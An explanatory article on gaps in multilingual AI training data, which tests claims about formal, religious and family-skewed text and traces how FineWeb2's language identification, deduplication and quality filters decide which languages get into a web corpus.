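# Gaps in multilingual AI training data: why formal text, religious text and a few language families dominate

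## What are the gaps in multilingual training data?

Multilingual training data is the text from which language models and machine translation systems learn languages. Engineers take most of it from the web and the rest from smaller sets of human-translated sentences. They can gather billions of web pages in English, but for most of the 7,000 or so other languages they find a few pages, a Bible translation or nothing at all.

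In March 2026, a team at Meta presented Omnilingual MT, a machine translation system for more than 1,600 languages (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). The paper, also titled *Omnilingual MT*, names five resources that have enlarged the supply of multilingual text. These are datasets made from Bible translations; GATITOS, a list of 4,000 words and short phrases that translators rendered from English into 173 languages; SMOL, a set of translated sentences and short documents in more than 100 languages; and FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0, two large collections of web text. The team writes that these resources "exhibit systematic gaps", with too much formal language, religious text and text from well-documented language families, and too little dialect, colloquial writing and text in marginalised languages. It concludes that a larger dataset does not reliably bring broader or fairer coverage.

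The paper makes this claim in a few sentences of its background section and gives no figures for it. The closest it comes to a measurement is in an appendix, where the team counted grammatical features such as tense, person and polite forms of address in SMOL and two other small translated datasets, one of them its own. The team did not count these features in Bible datasets, GATITOS, FineWeb2 or HPLT 3.0. It also had a reason to stress the gaps, because it was presenting new training sets meant to fill them. The claim may still be right, but it covers five very different sources. A Gospel, a 4,000-entry word list and 20 terabytes of web pages can hardly all be formal in the same way, and part of SMOL consists of documents that its makers generated by machine to cover many topics. The sections that follow therefore test the claim part by part.

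### How a model learns from text

A language model starts by learning to predict. Software cuts a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model estimates how probable every possible next token is, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes up the sum

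$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

That sum measures how well the model continues the texts in its corpus, not how well it knows a language as such. If the only text in some language is the Gospel of Mark, training makes the model better at continuing the Gospel of Mark, and anything else it can do in that language has to carry over from related ones.

Translation systems also learn from parallel data, meaning text in two or more languages that someone has aligned sentence by sentence or document by document. Here the model receives a source text $x$ and learns to predict its translation $y$:

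$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Alastruey and colleagues fine-tune their models this way with "teacher forcing," in which the model sees the correct beginning of the translation at each step instead of its own guesses so far. The direction of translation matters a good deal, because a model only has to understand the smaller language to translate into English, but has to write it to translate out of English. When it writes, it imitates the style of its examples. The team therefore considers old, formal scripture acceptable for teaching a model to understand a language, but expects a "very unnatural style" from a model that learns to write from it.

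Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little usable digital text or few language tools, however many people speak it. There is no agreed cut-off. Omnilingual MT classes a language as low-resource if it has fewer than one million parallel documents, most of which are single sentences, and as extremely low-resource if it has fewer than 40,000, about the size of a Bible plus one other source. The paper acknowledges that such definitions are somewhat arbitrary.

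Most open pretraining corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes how its team built a multilingual corpus from 96 snapshots of the archive, dating from summer 2013 to April 2024. They removed adult websites with a blocklist and extracted the running text from each page's code. A language identification program then gave each page one of roughly 1,900 language labels and a confidence score, and the team dropped pages that scored below the threshold for their language. They kept one page from each cluster of near-identical pages, then filtered out pages with signs of junk, such as heavy repetition or a lack of the language's most common words. About five billion documents remained. Pages in a language the program has no label for are either dropped or labeled as another language.

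### Register and domain

Register is the variety of a language used in a particular situation, while domain is the subject area. The same person writes "I regret that I shall be unable to attend" to a court and "can't make it, sorry" to a friend, which is a difference in register. A lentil soup recipe belongs to the cooking domain whether it appears in a printed cookbook or a text message.

Alastruey and colleagues note two separate faults in the Bible as training data: it covers few subjects, and its language is often very old and formal. A new translation in everyday speech would fix the register but not add subjects, while health ministry leaflets would add subjects but keep the formal register. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) found the Bible or Jehovah's Witness publications among the data sources of at least twelve papers. The reviewers say such texts use archaic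 vocabulary and differ from the language of everyday speech, law, medicine and journalism. They infer that models trained mainly on these texts will do badly in health care, education and commerce, which is reasonable, though the passage doesn't test it.

### Four kinds of gap

The most basic gap is that some languages are missing from a corpus entirely. This may be because nobody has put any text in the language online, no program can recognise it, or the only texts have licences that rule out their use. Some languages lack even a Bible translation. Corpus builders have made quick progress on this gap, at least. The corpus behind *mT5* (2020), a multilingual model from Google, covered 101 languages, or 107 if the romanised versions of six of them are counted separately. By 2025 FineWeb2 covered 1,868 language-script pairs, a measure that counts a language once for each writing system. Standard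 Arabic, for example, counts twice because it appears in both Arabic and Latin letters.

These figures measure coverage, the number of languages that a corpus or model includes, but not how much text there is in each language or how good it is. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, a study of language resources across 6,003 languages, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "representation washing" for efforts that inflate coverage statistics while still serving the added languages poorly. A corpus can list a language while containing almost no text in it. About a third of FineWeb2's language-script pairs have 100 documents or fewer. Such thin coverage is easy to spot by counting documents.

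It is harder to notice that a language has only one kind of text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports which websites appear most often in version 2 of the HPLT collection. No single source clearly dominated the medium and large sets. In the smaller sets, Wikipedia was usually the most frequent website, and religious and biblical material was also very common. Such a set may contain thousands of pages but no conversation, writing about football or everyday complaints.

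The last kind of gap occurs when a file labeled as one language contains text in another. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language datasets in five public corpora. In 15 of the samples, they found no correct sentences. Some of the bad lines were in the wrong language, and others were not language at all. In the parallel datasets, which pair sentences with their translations, many of the bad lines were mistranslations. Counting lines would not have revealed these problems, because the files were not empty. Reading a sample is an easy way to find them, though, since even people who did not speak a language could usually tell that something was wrong.

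The four gaps overlap, and filling one can hide another. Alastruey and colleagues give the example of text in a regional variety of Arabic that is labeled with the code for Arabic in general. This adds a little unneeded text to the general category and makes the regional variety appear to have less text than it does. They also found that their model translated some languages badly despite having more than a million parallel documents for each, and they suspect that the text was very poor or very narrow in range. This explanation is a hypothesis based on examining the exceptions by hand, but it is the paper's most direct support for the idea that the amount of data alone does not determine how well a model handles a language.

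### Two senses of "well documented"

Omnilingual MT does not specify which of two very different meanings of "well documented" it uses. Linguists call a language well documented when it has a written grammar, a dictionary and recordings of its speakers, while corpus builders mean that it has a lot of digital text.

*GlottoScope*, part of the Glottolog catalogue of the world's languages maintained by linguists, records how thoroughly each language has been described. Of 7,902 languages, 2,001 have a grammar of more than 300 pages, 985 have a shorter one and 1,972 have a grammar sketch, which together make up 63%. Another 1,896 have a wordlist or less. *Hire a Linguist!* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60% of languages have a grammar book and 75% have a dictionary, but 95% lack 100,000 sentences, the paper's minimum for training a language model. The 60% seems to include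 sketches, since full grammars alone cover only 38% of languages in Glottolog's count. Thousands of languages are therefore reasonably well described but have next to no text for a model to learn from.

Glottolog ranks a New Testament one level below a grammar sketch, so a language that outsiders know mainly through its New Testament counts as poorly described. But in a parallel corpus, the same book supplies several thousand aligned verses, which is more aligned text than most languages have.

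The number of people who speak a language is not a reliable guide to how much text it has, either. *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale* (Simons, Thomas and White, 2022) used the lists of supported languages from 143 digital tools, including keyboards, spell checkers, translation services and voice assistants, to score 7,829 languages by how many kinds of tool supported them. It rated 33 languages as thriving and found no support for 3,996. Latin ranked 80th, while Aimaq, which has nearly two million speakers, had no support. The paper treats researchers' archives, a community's own use of its language online and software support as three separate traits, and measures only the last. Its scores are therefore a stand-in for the amount of text, and probably a rough one, since people can send messages in a language that no tool supports.

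Some small languages have more digital resources than their size would suggest. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) describes Komi-Zyrian, which has text and audio corpora and many digital dictionaries, and Skolt Sami, which has a large multilingual online dictionary and software that analyses its word forms. Its author notes that other endangered languages may have no digital resources at all. Occhini and colleagues estimate that more than a thousand languages that AI does not yet serve well have the foundations for language technology. For many of them the foundation is web text, parallel data or a Bible, but for others it is grammars, linguists' archives and community preservation projects, which a web crawler will mostly miss.

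However, the claim is about language families, which can be checked separately. *A quantitative and typological study of Early Slavic participle clauses* (2024), a work of historical linguistics, includes a comparison of a parallel Bible corpus of about 1,450 languages with Glottolog's list of all languages.

| Family | Share of the world's languages | Share of languages in the Bible corpus |
|---|---|---|
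| Atlantic-Congo | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| Austronesian | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Indo-European | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear Trans New Guinea | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Pama-Nyungan (Australia) | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Otomanguean (Mexico) | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Austroasiatic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Sign languages | 2.1% | none |

Indo-European, the family of English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi, gets almost exactly its share. The families with clearly more than their share are from New Guinea and Mexico, and few people would call them rich in digital text. Australian languages and sign languages are heavily underrepresented. This is only one collection of Bibles, and other compilers may have chosen differently, but it doesn't support the idea that Bible datasets favour the families with the most text. But the table counts each language once, however much text the web holds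 in it. The volume of text could still be strongly biased towards a few families, and volume is the measure to check in web corpora.

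## How unevenly is text spread across languages?

Web text is spread extremely unevenly across languages. Penedo and colleagues report that 1,226 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs have more than 100 documents, 474 have more than 1,000 and 203 have at least 10,000. The typical pair therefore has a few hundred documents, while Russian has 699 million.

Other corpora are similarly uneven. *DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) groups the languages in ten web corpora by number of documents. In mC4, the corpus behind mT5, 43 of 101 languages have more than a million documents. An early release of FineWeb2 lists 1,915 languages, about 19 times as many, but only 72 have more than a million documents. The paper's own corpus, also called DCAD-2000, combines FineWeb2 with other collections and newer crawls. In it, 155 languages have more than a million documents, about 80 more than in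 the FineWeb2 release, but 2,003 of its 2,282 languages still have fewer than 100,000.

*HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports that the new HPLT release has two to three times as much non-English text as FineWeb2 or the previous HPLT release. But the new release covers only about 200 languages, so nearly all of the extra text is in languages that already had some text. FineWeb2 is still the better corpus for studying the imbalance, because it covers many more languages and has detailed published counts for each one.

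### Bytes and words

Penedo and colleagues give word counts, document counts and disk sizes for the 80 largest languages. Russian takes up 5.82 terabytes, Mandarin 2.42, German 1.51, Japanese 1.50, Spanish 1.32 and French 1.11. Together the six take up 13.7 terabytes, about two-thirds of the corpus.

Disk size overstates the amount of text in some writing systems, though. UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text, stores an unaccented Latin letter in one byte, a Cyrillic, Greek or Arabic letter in two, and a Devanagari, Thai or Chinese character in three. In FineWeb2 the average Russian word takes up about ten bytes and the average German word about six, even though German words are not short. Russian has nearly four times as much text as German by disk size, but 2.2 times as much by word count. Across the 80 languages, it makes up 28% of the bytes but 18% of the words. The choice of unit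 can even reverse the order of two languages. Malayalam, spoken in southern India, takes up more than three times as much disk space as Galician but has fewer words.

Words are not a perfect unit either. Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers don't put spaces between words, so software has to decide where each one ends. For languages without such software, FineWeb2 used a program made for a closely related language. Malayalam also expresses in one long word what Galician spreads over several, so a word count understates the amount of Malayalam text. The choice of unit hardly affects the overall concentration, because the six largest languages hold about two-thirds of the text whether it is measured in words or bytes.

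Some of the lower rows look odd. Latin has 715 million words, more than Swahili. Middle High German, which people spoke between about 1050 and 1500, has 506 million, in documents that average 6,000 words. The web is unlikely to hold nearly as much medieval German as Swahili, so the language identification program probably put some other kind of text under that label.

FineWeb2 also leaves out English, which has a separate dataset, FineWeb. *Language Data Visualization*, a chart by the AI research group EleutherAI that plots text against speakers, puts FineWeb at about 11.5 trillion words, based on its 15 trillion tokens and a typical 1.3 tokens per English word. The 80 languages in the FineWeb2 table total about 3.3 trillion words, so English would make up more than three-quarters of the two datasets combined. This is probably too high, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each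 snapshot of Common Crawl, whereas FineWeb2 keeps one copy across all 96 snapshots. An English page that stayed online for five years can therefore be counted many times, while a similar Russian page is counted once. About 40% of documents in the raw archive passed the test for English.

### Language families

The same table can be used to check the claim about language families by word count. The next table compares each family's share of the world's languages, taken from the Bible corpus comparison above, with its share of the words in FineWeb2's 80 largest languages.

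| Family | Share of the world's languages | Share of words in FineWeb2's 80 largest languages |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 7.8% | 63% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 5.8% | 16% |
| Austronesian | 16.9% | 2% |
| Austroasiatic | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Atlantic-Congo | 18.1% | 0.02% |
| Nuclear Trans New Guinea | 4.1% | none |
| Pama-Nyungan (Australia) | 3.5% | none |
| Otomanguean (Mexico) | 2.4% | none |

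Japanese, which belongs to a tiny family of its own, adds another 10%. The remaining 1,788 language-script pairs are each smaller than 2.4 gigabytes and would hardly change the large shares, though they would add a little to Atlantic-Congo, whose only member in the top 80 is Swahili. Including English at EleutherAI's estimate raises the Indo-European share to about 92%. Even if that figure is inflated, text from a few language families dominates web corpora.

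But belonging to the Indo-European family explains little about how much text a language has. Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Nepali, Marathi, Gujarati, Panjabi, Sinhala and Odia are all Indo-European, and together they have 25.5 billion words in their main scripts. Danish alone has 28 billion. Text is concentrated in the languages of Europe, most of which happen to be Indo-European. Hungarian and Finnish, which are not, each have more text than Hindi. Adding Indo-European languages to a corpus less often to correct the imbalance would therefore penalise Odia because Spanish has so much text.

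### Text and speakers

A language with more speakers might be expected to have more text, so a fairer comparison divides the amount of text by the number of speakers. The speaker numbers are less reliable than the text counts. EleutherAI takes them mainly from Glottolog, which tends to count native speakers, and fills the gaps from Wikidata, which often includes people who learned the language later. It warns that the two sources are not strictly comparable. The speaker figures in the table below are rounded general estimates that include second-language speakers, and estimates for Swahili in particular vary widely. The word counts come from FineWeb2's table.

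| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | Speakers, roughly | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.70 billion | 0.35 million | 4,800 |
| Russian | 589 billion | 255 million | 2,300 |
| Basque | 0.71 billion | 0.8 million | 900 |
| Bengali | 6.15 billion | 280 million | 22 |
| Swahili | 0.57 billion | 85 million | 7 |
| Amharic | 0.24 billion | 60 million | 4 |

Icelandic has about three times as many words of text as Swahili and seven times as many as Amharic, with a tiny fraction of the speakers. Disagreement over who counts as a speaker can't explain the gap, because Swahili would need to have only about 120,000 speakers, and Amharic about 50,000, to match Icelandic's number of words per speaker.

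Bengali is one of the largest languages in the world, but it has far less text than English in training corpora. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on how AI infrastructure serves underrepresented languages, describes the two languages as having broadly comparable numbers of native speakers. English accounts for about 49.5% of web content. The paper compares about 30 billion Bengali tokens in Sangraha, a large collection of text in 22 Indian languages, with about two trillion English tokens in Common Corpus, a ratio of about 67 to one. In FineWeb and FineWeb2, the ratio is closer to 1,900 to one without adjusting for repeated English pages, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which corpora are compared. The paper also argues that differences in internet access are not the main reason for the gap.

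### Africa

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but hardly any of the web is in them. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (October 2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact lab at the University of Pretoria, puts their share of Common Crawl at 0.057% of pages. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Common Crawl's language labels cover only 28 African languages. A volunteer campaign to get more African websites into the crawl has also been raising the share.

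The team then gathered as much open African text as it could from FineWeb2, HPLT, Wikipedia, several other collections and newly crawled pages. It started with 26.6 million documents and removed about nine million that were too short and one million exact duplicates. That left 16.5 million documents with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. This is less text than FineWeb2 has in Danish alone, since a word is usually at least one token and often several.

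Within that pool, the distribution is just as lopsided as it is worldwide. Five languages account for two-thirds of the tokens, and Afrikaans and Swahili alone make up about half. The lab puts Swahili's share at 18.8%, which leaves around 30% for Afrikaans. So even in a collection made specifically for Africa, the largest single part is in an Indo-European language that developed from Dutch. At the other end, 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each and together make up about 0.1% of the pool. Of these, 86 have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

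### Languages with nothing at all

Word counts exist only for languages that appear in a corpus, so covering the rest requires a list of all languages. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) gives each of 8,168 languages from Glottolog a score from 0 to 100 for the resources it has. The score combines six dimensions. Three count how many large multilingual corpora (out of nine), multilingual models (out of eleven) and benchmarks, or standard tests for models (out of nine), include the language. Two more count the grammars and dictionaries that Glottolog lists for it, and the last covers parallel data in OPUS, an online collection of translated texts.

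For every dimension except parallel data, a raw count $c_r$ becomes a value between 0 and 1:

$$n_r = \min\left(1, \frac{\ln(1+c_r)}{\ln(1+M_r)}\right)$$

Here $M_r$ is the highest count that matters, which is the number of sources for corpora, models and benchmarks, 30 for grammars and 20 for dictionaries. Because of the logarithm, the first corpus or grammar adds much more than the tenth. For parallel data, Massoud and Ahmadi combine the number of OPUS corpora that include the language, the number of languages it is paired with and the number of sentences. The total is then a weighted average:

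$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_r w_r n_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

The weights are 6 for models, 5 each for corpora and benchmarks, 4 for parallel data and 2 each for grammars and dictionaries. A language with one grammar, one dictionary and nothing else scores 3.6. A language that appears only in FineWeb2 scores 6.3, whether FineWeb2 has 20 pages of it or 20 million. In almost every category, the index measures whether a resource exists and ignores the amount and quality of text, so it probably overstates the resources small languages have. Massoud and Ahmadi acknowledge this. When they compared their scores with model performance, the single most relevant dimension predicted performance better than the total did.

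Even with that generous method, 6,012 languages (73.6%) score below 10, including 3,609 that score zero. Only 2.4% score above 50. Because the weights are a matter of judgement, Massoud and Ahmadi recalculated the scores 1,000 times, changing each weight at random by up to half. The share of languages below 10 stayed between 68.4% and 75.9%, so it does not depend much on the weights, though the ranking of languages in the middle does.

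Languages with more speakers tend to score higher, but the relationship is loose. The rank correlation between score and population is 0.456, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings are identical. Basque and Welsh score far better than their size would suggest, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to work by institutions and language communities. FineWeb2 also has a lot of Basque text for the number of people who speak it, at 900 words per speaker.

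Malay is the strangest case, with roughly 250 million speakers in the index and a score of only 24. The speaker count under Malay's language code covers a whole continuum of related varieties, but researchers file most of the data under the code for Indonesian, which ranks 11th in the world. Another 5.6 billion words in FineWeb2 are under a separate code for Standard Malay. Malay speakers therefore have much more text than the score suggests, and a low score can reflect how text is filed rather than a lack of it.

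### Does a grammar bring data?

ABAQUS also allows a test of the claim that well-documented languages dominate, if "well-documented" means described by linguists. It finds 2,964 languages with at least one grammar, close to the number in Glottolog's own overview, and 2,916 with a dictionary. About 1,840 of the 8,168 languages (22.5%) appear in at least one of the nine corpora. Only 690 have parallel data in the OPUS collections, and 210 appear in a benchmark. Even if every language in the corpora had a grammar, more than 1,100 languages with a grammar would be missing from all nine.

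Apart from corpora and models, which overlap almost completely, the dimensions are weakly correlated, at between 0.2 and 0.5. A language with a grammar is somewhat more likely to have digital resources too, but a grammar clearly doesn't guarantee it a place in a corpus. In the corpus builders' sense, however, the claim is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why some languages have text and others don't.

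Models cover 29% of languages, compared with 22.5% for corpora. Much of the difference is due to Omnilingual MT, the system whose paper makes the claim about gaps. It is the only model in the index for 499 languages, and 452 of those have no other digital resource, only grammars and dictionaries.

Before such indexes, researchers often relied on six classes that Pratik Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2020. The classes sort about 2,500 languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had, from class 0, with the least, to class 5, the "Winners", which include English, Spanish, German and Japanese. Massoud and Ahmadi compared these classes with ABAQUS scores for 1,882 languages. In 96.2% of pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class also had the higher score. Class 0 is very mixed, with scores from 0 to 60. About 12% of its languages have no resources,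 41% have only grammars or dictionaries, and 47% have at least one digital resource.

### Data that catalogues miss

Some of the apparent scarcity may come from where researchers look for data. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, checked the 200 most widely spoken languages in two catalogues that researchers often use to judge how much data a language has: the LRE Map, a registry that relies largely on authors to submit their datasets, and the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes datasets under licence. Neither catalogue listed any datasets for 118 of the languages, and another 23 had at most about one dataset per ten million speakers.

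Tan and Duan then searched the research literature for those 141 languages. For each one, they collected up to 400 papers that mentioned its name together with words such as "corpus" or "dataset", and had a language model pick out citations that referred to a dataset in that language. They checked the resulting 812 candidates by hand and merged them into 609 datasets in 53 languages. Counts for the same language can differ widely between sources. For Indonesian, the LRE Map lists 31 resources, a community project called NusaCrowd lists 137, and Tan and Duan found 196. For Marathi, the catalogues showed 14 and Tan and Duan found 41.

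These are counts of datasets, many of which may be small and made for a single task, so they cannot make up for a shortage of billions of words. The search found nothing for 88 of the 141 languages, though it would have missed datasets that nobody cites or that authors describe without using the language's usual name. Only 356 of the 609 datasets still had a working public link.

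## Which steps in building a corpus decide which languages get in?

A corpus's word count for Swahili is the number of words on pages that a program labelled as Swahili and that no later filter removed. Penedo and colleagues published the whole FineWeb2 procedure, including its thresholds and many of the experiments behind them, so anyone can follow a page from the web archive to the finished corpus. A small language can lose text at nearly every step. At some steps it also gains text in other languages, which can do more harm because it makes the language's corpus look larger than it is.

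### Getting a label

Some pages can be lost before FineWeb2's own steps begin, because the team started with the pages left over from its English dataset, FineWeb. An older program with 176 language labels had scored every page, and pages that scored at least 0.65 for English went to FineWeb. A page in Nigerian Pidgin, or in another creole that takes most of its words from English, never reached the multilingual procedure if it scored that high.

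Language identifiers can mistake other languages for English, though nobody has published a count of the pages affected. To build *CommonLID*, a test set for language identification, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) used a program called langid.py to remove English lines from their data. It flagged so many genuine lines in Nigerian Pidgin, Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Southern Sotho and Shona as English that the team had to exempt those languages from the filter.

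The remaining pages went to GlotLID, an identifier with labels for about 1,880 languages. Like most identifiers that corpus builders use, it compares the short letter sequences in a text with those typical of each language. Penedo and colleagues judged that neural classifiers built like today's language models were too slow and needed too much computing power for billions of pages. A corpus built this way can't cover more languages than its identifier has labels for, and earlier corpora used identifiers with far fewer labels: 107 for mC4, 176 for CC-100 and CulturaX, and 193 for version 2 of HPLT.

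More than 5,000 languages have no GlotLID label. If a page in one of these languages uses a writing system that GlotLID doesn't support, it gets a special label for unknown scripts and drops out. If the page is in Latin letters, GlotLID can only assign one of its existing labels, often that of a related language. The page drops out later if its confidence score is low, but if the score is high, it stays in the related language's corpus. Researchers call this an "out-of-model cousin" error.

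A longer list of labels reduces such errors but doesn't always lead to better models. Penedo and colleagues trained one set of models on pages labelled by GlotLID and another on pages labelled by the 176-label program. The GlotLID models were better for languages with plenty of text and slightly worse for languages with little. The team still chose GlotLID because it covers more languages.

### Rare languages and false alarms

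Suppose a crawl holds a billion pages, 1,000 of them in a small language. Even if a language identifier finds 900 of those and wrongly gives the language's label to only one in every 100,000 other pages, it mislabels about 10,000 pages. The resulting corpus has about 10,900 pages, and only about 8% of them are in the small language.

Penedo and colleagues give the general formula, which they take from earlier work at Google:

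$$\text{precision} = \frac{x \cdot r}{x \cdot r + (1 - x) \cdot f}$$

Precision is the share of labelled pages that are in the language, $x$ is the language's true share of the crawl, $r$ is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of other pages that wrongly get the label. In the example, $x$ is one in a million, $r$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.00001. Finding all 1,000 pages would raise precision only to 9%. To reach 90%, the identifier could mislabel only one in ten million pages from other languages. For a language with ten million pages in the same crawl, 10,000 wrong pages among nine million right ones would barely lower precision.

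Real identifiers may do worse than the one in the example. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 0.006% for a later version of GlotLID across 1,351 languages. At that rate, about 60,000 wrong pages would be added to the 900 right ones, and precision would fall to 1.5%. The measurement used a mixture of test sets rather than a crawl, and individual languages can differ widely from the average. Most pages wrongly labeled as a small language are in a larger, related language, so a rare language with no large relative can still have a clean corpus.

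For *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google (2020) trained language identifiers on up to 1,629 languages. On text held back from training, the identifiers did about as well as published ones that averaged over 90%. But when the team used them to collect web text and had people check it, only about 5% was in the right language for many of the smaller languages. Caswell and colleagues blamed the rarity of these languages, the difference between clean test text and web text, the similarity of some languages, and identifiers too simple to tell them apart. With better methods, they still collected at least 100,000 fairly clean sentences in each of more than 500 languages. A year later, volunteers who read samples for *Quality at a Glance* also found text in the wrong language in corpora already in use.

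FineWeb2 also reports that, in its own data, when a small language had a large close relative, pages in the larger language sometimes made up more than 90% of what the language identifier collected for the smaller one.

### Setting the confidence threshold

A corpus builder has to decide how low a confidence score to accept. The mC4 team required 0.7 for every language, and the CC-100 team 0.5. Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language instead:

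$$\max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \text{standard deviation}\}\}$$

The formula uses the median and standard deviation of the scores of all pages with that label. If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.07, the threshold is 0.88, which is close to Arabic's threshold. Half of the data labelled as Swahili scored below 0.186, so the median minus the standard deviation is below 0.3, and the threshold is set to the formula's lower limit of 0.3.

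That threshold of 0.3 removed 64% of the data labelled as Swahili, but the team's tests suggest that this helped. They trained models on the Swahili data at several thresholds and gave each an overall score across a set of tests, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. The model scored 8.8% without a threshold, 10.9% at 0.3, and 11.6% at 0.544, which removed 70% of the data. Most of the discarded pages were probably junk or in other languages.

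The formula didn't suit every language. It was too strict for Hindi, setting a threshold of 0.68, which removed 20 to 25% of the data. The best threshold was between 0.48 and 0.56, which removed 5 to 10%. For Chinese it was too lenient, at 0.74 when the best results came from about 0.9. The differences in model scores were small, about half a percentage point for Hindi.

A page can score low because it is junk, or because it is written in a dialect or style that the identifier wasn't trained on. The team could check this for Swahili by training models, but nobody can run that test for a language with 300 pages, so the lower limit of 0.3 applies whatever the reason for the low scores.

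### Rules learned from Wikipedia

The next step removes near-copies. The software cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words and compares compact summaries of them in 14 groups of eight. If two pages share a fraction $s$ of their five-word runs, the chance that it treats them as copies is roughly

$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

Deduplication has a 92% chance of matching two pages that share four-fifths of their word runs and a 5% chance of matching two that share half. In a small language, this step mostly removes repeated text, though the result also depends on the program that splits text into words, which for many languages was built for a related language.

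The quality filters remove more text. One keeps a page only if it contains at least two stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of" in English. A list of products or a page of computer code usually fails, and so should a page in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues built each language's stopword list from the most frequent words in its Wikipedia, or in GlotLID's training text if it had no Wikipedia.

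These filters failed badly for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with around a million native speakers. After the language and stopword filters, the Dagbani corpus still held two terabytes, more than German has in the finished FineWeb2, and most of it was English and German. Editors had copied many English articles into the Dagbani Wikipedia to translate later, so the list of common Dagbani words was full of English words and let English pages through. The identifier's makers may also have trained it on Wikipedia text with the same flaw, which would explain why it labeled English pages as Dagbani. The team removed reference sections, articles in the wrong script and articles that looked English from the text of every Wikipedia, then made new lists. Filtering with the new Dagbani list removed more than 99% of the pages. Many other languages also had English words on their lists, but few would have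 drawn attention without a total as implausible as Dagbani's.

Several of the numeric limits also come from Wikipedia, such as the longest allowed average word or the largest share of lines without final punctuation. Limits that suit English don't suit German, whose words are longer, or Chinese, whose words are shorter. The team trained 207 small models to compare ways of adapting the limits. For one group of filters, the best method set each limit to cut off the most extreme 10% of the language's Wikipedia. These filters removed an average of 40% of web pages in the nine test languages. For a second group, the best method also drew its limits from Wikipedia, and those filters removed 47%. Most web pages aren't laid out like an encyclopedia, so the filters favour formal prose.

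One limit requires every page to have at least 50 words, whatever its language. Pages in languages with long words, such as Malayalam, need more text to reach that minimum.

### Word lists for contaminated languages

For small languages, the team added a final check for pages in the wrong language. It compiled a list for each language of words that are common in that language and rare in others. A word qualifies if at least 85% of its occurrences in GlotLID's training text are in that language. For example, a word that appears 90 times in Bavarian and ten times in all other languages combined qualifies.

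The team then took 10,000 pages from each of about 1,900 languages and measured contamination as the share of pages without a single word from that language's list. About a third of the languages scored above 10%, and in those the team deleted every page without a listed word. In Nigerian Pidgin, this rule deleted genuine pages, because the language shares most of its vocabulary with English and its list was short. The team made an exception there and kept any page whose web address contained a term such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng".

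To see how well this worked, native speakers read 2,000 random pages in each of three languages.

| Language | Right language before the filter | Right language after the filter | Genuine pages that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter made the Bavarian corpus good. It made the Gilaki corpus 13 times cleaner, but nearly three-quarters of the remaining text is in other languages. It hardly improved the Moroccan Arabic corpus. The survival rates for Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic are rough, because the speakers found only 42 genuine pages in one sample and 35 in the other.

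Moroccan Arabic is among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2, with 2.4 million documents and 844 million words, more than Swahili. If only 4% of those documents are actually in Moroccan Arabic, as in the sample, the true number is about 98,000. The others are presumably in Standard Arabic or another variety of Arabic.

The contamination scores may also be unreliable. About 750 of the 2,000 Moroccan pages passed the filter, and only 31 of them were in Moroccan Arabic. A page can therefore easily contain a "Moroccan" word without being in Moroccan Arabic, and the two-thirds of languages with scores below 10% may be less clean than they look. Penedo and colleagues blame the identifier's training text, which doesn't represent Moroccan Arabic well. The word lists come from the same text, so they have the same weakness. The team could have required several listed words per page instead of one,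 but this would have needed manual tuning and might have removed genuine pages.

### Nine test languages

Penedo and colleagues based nearly all of these choices on experiments in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each language they trained separate models of about 1.5 billion parameters, changing one step at a time, and compared the scores. The nine cover several families, scripts and levels of digital text, but no small languages. Even Swahili, which has the least text of the nine, has far more than the typical language in FineWeb2.

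The team then tested the finished procedure on German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese, which it had not used for tuning. Counting the tuning languages, models trained on FineWeb2 were better than those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. This is good evidence that the procedure works for languages of this size, though in some cases a corpus that specialists had built for one language did better.

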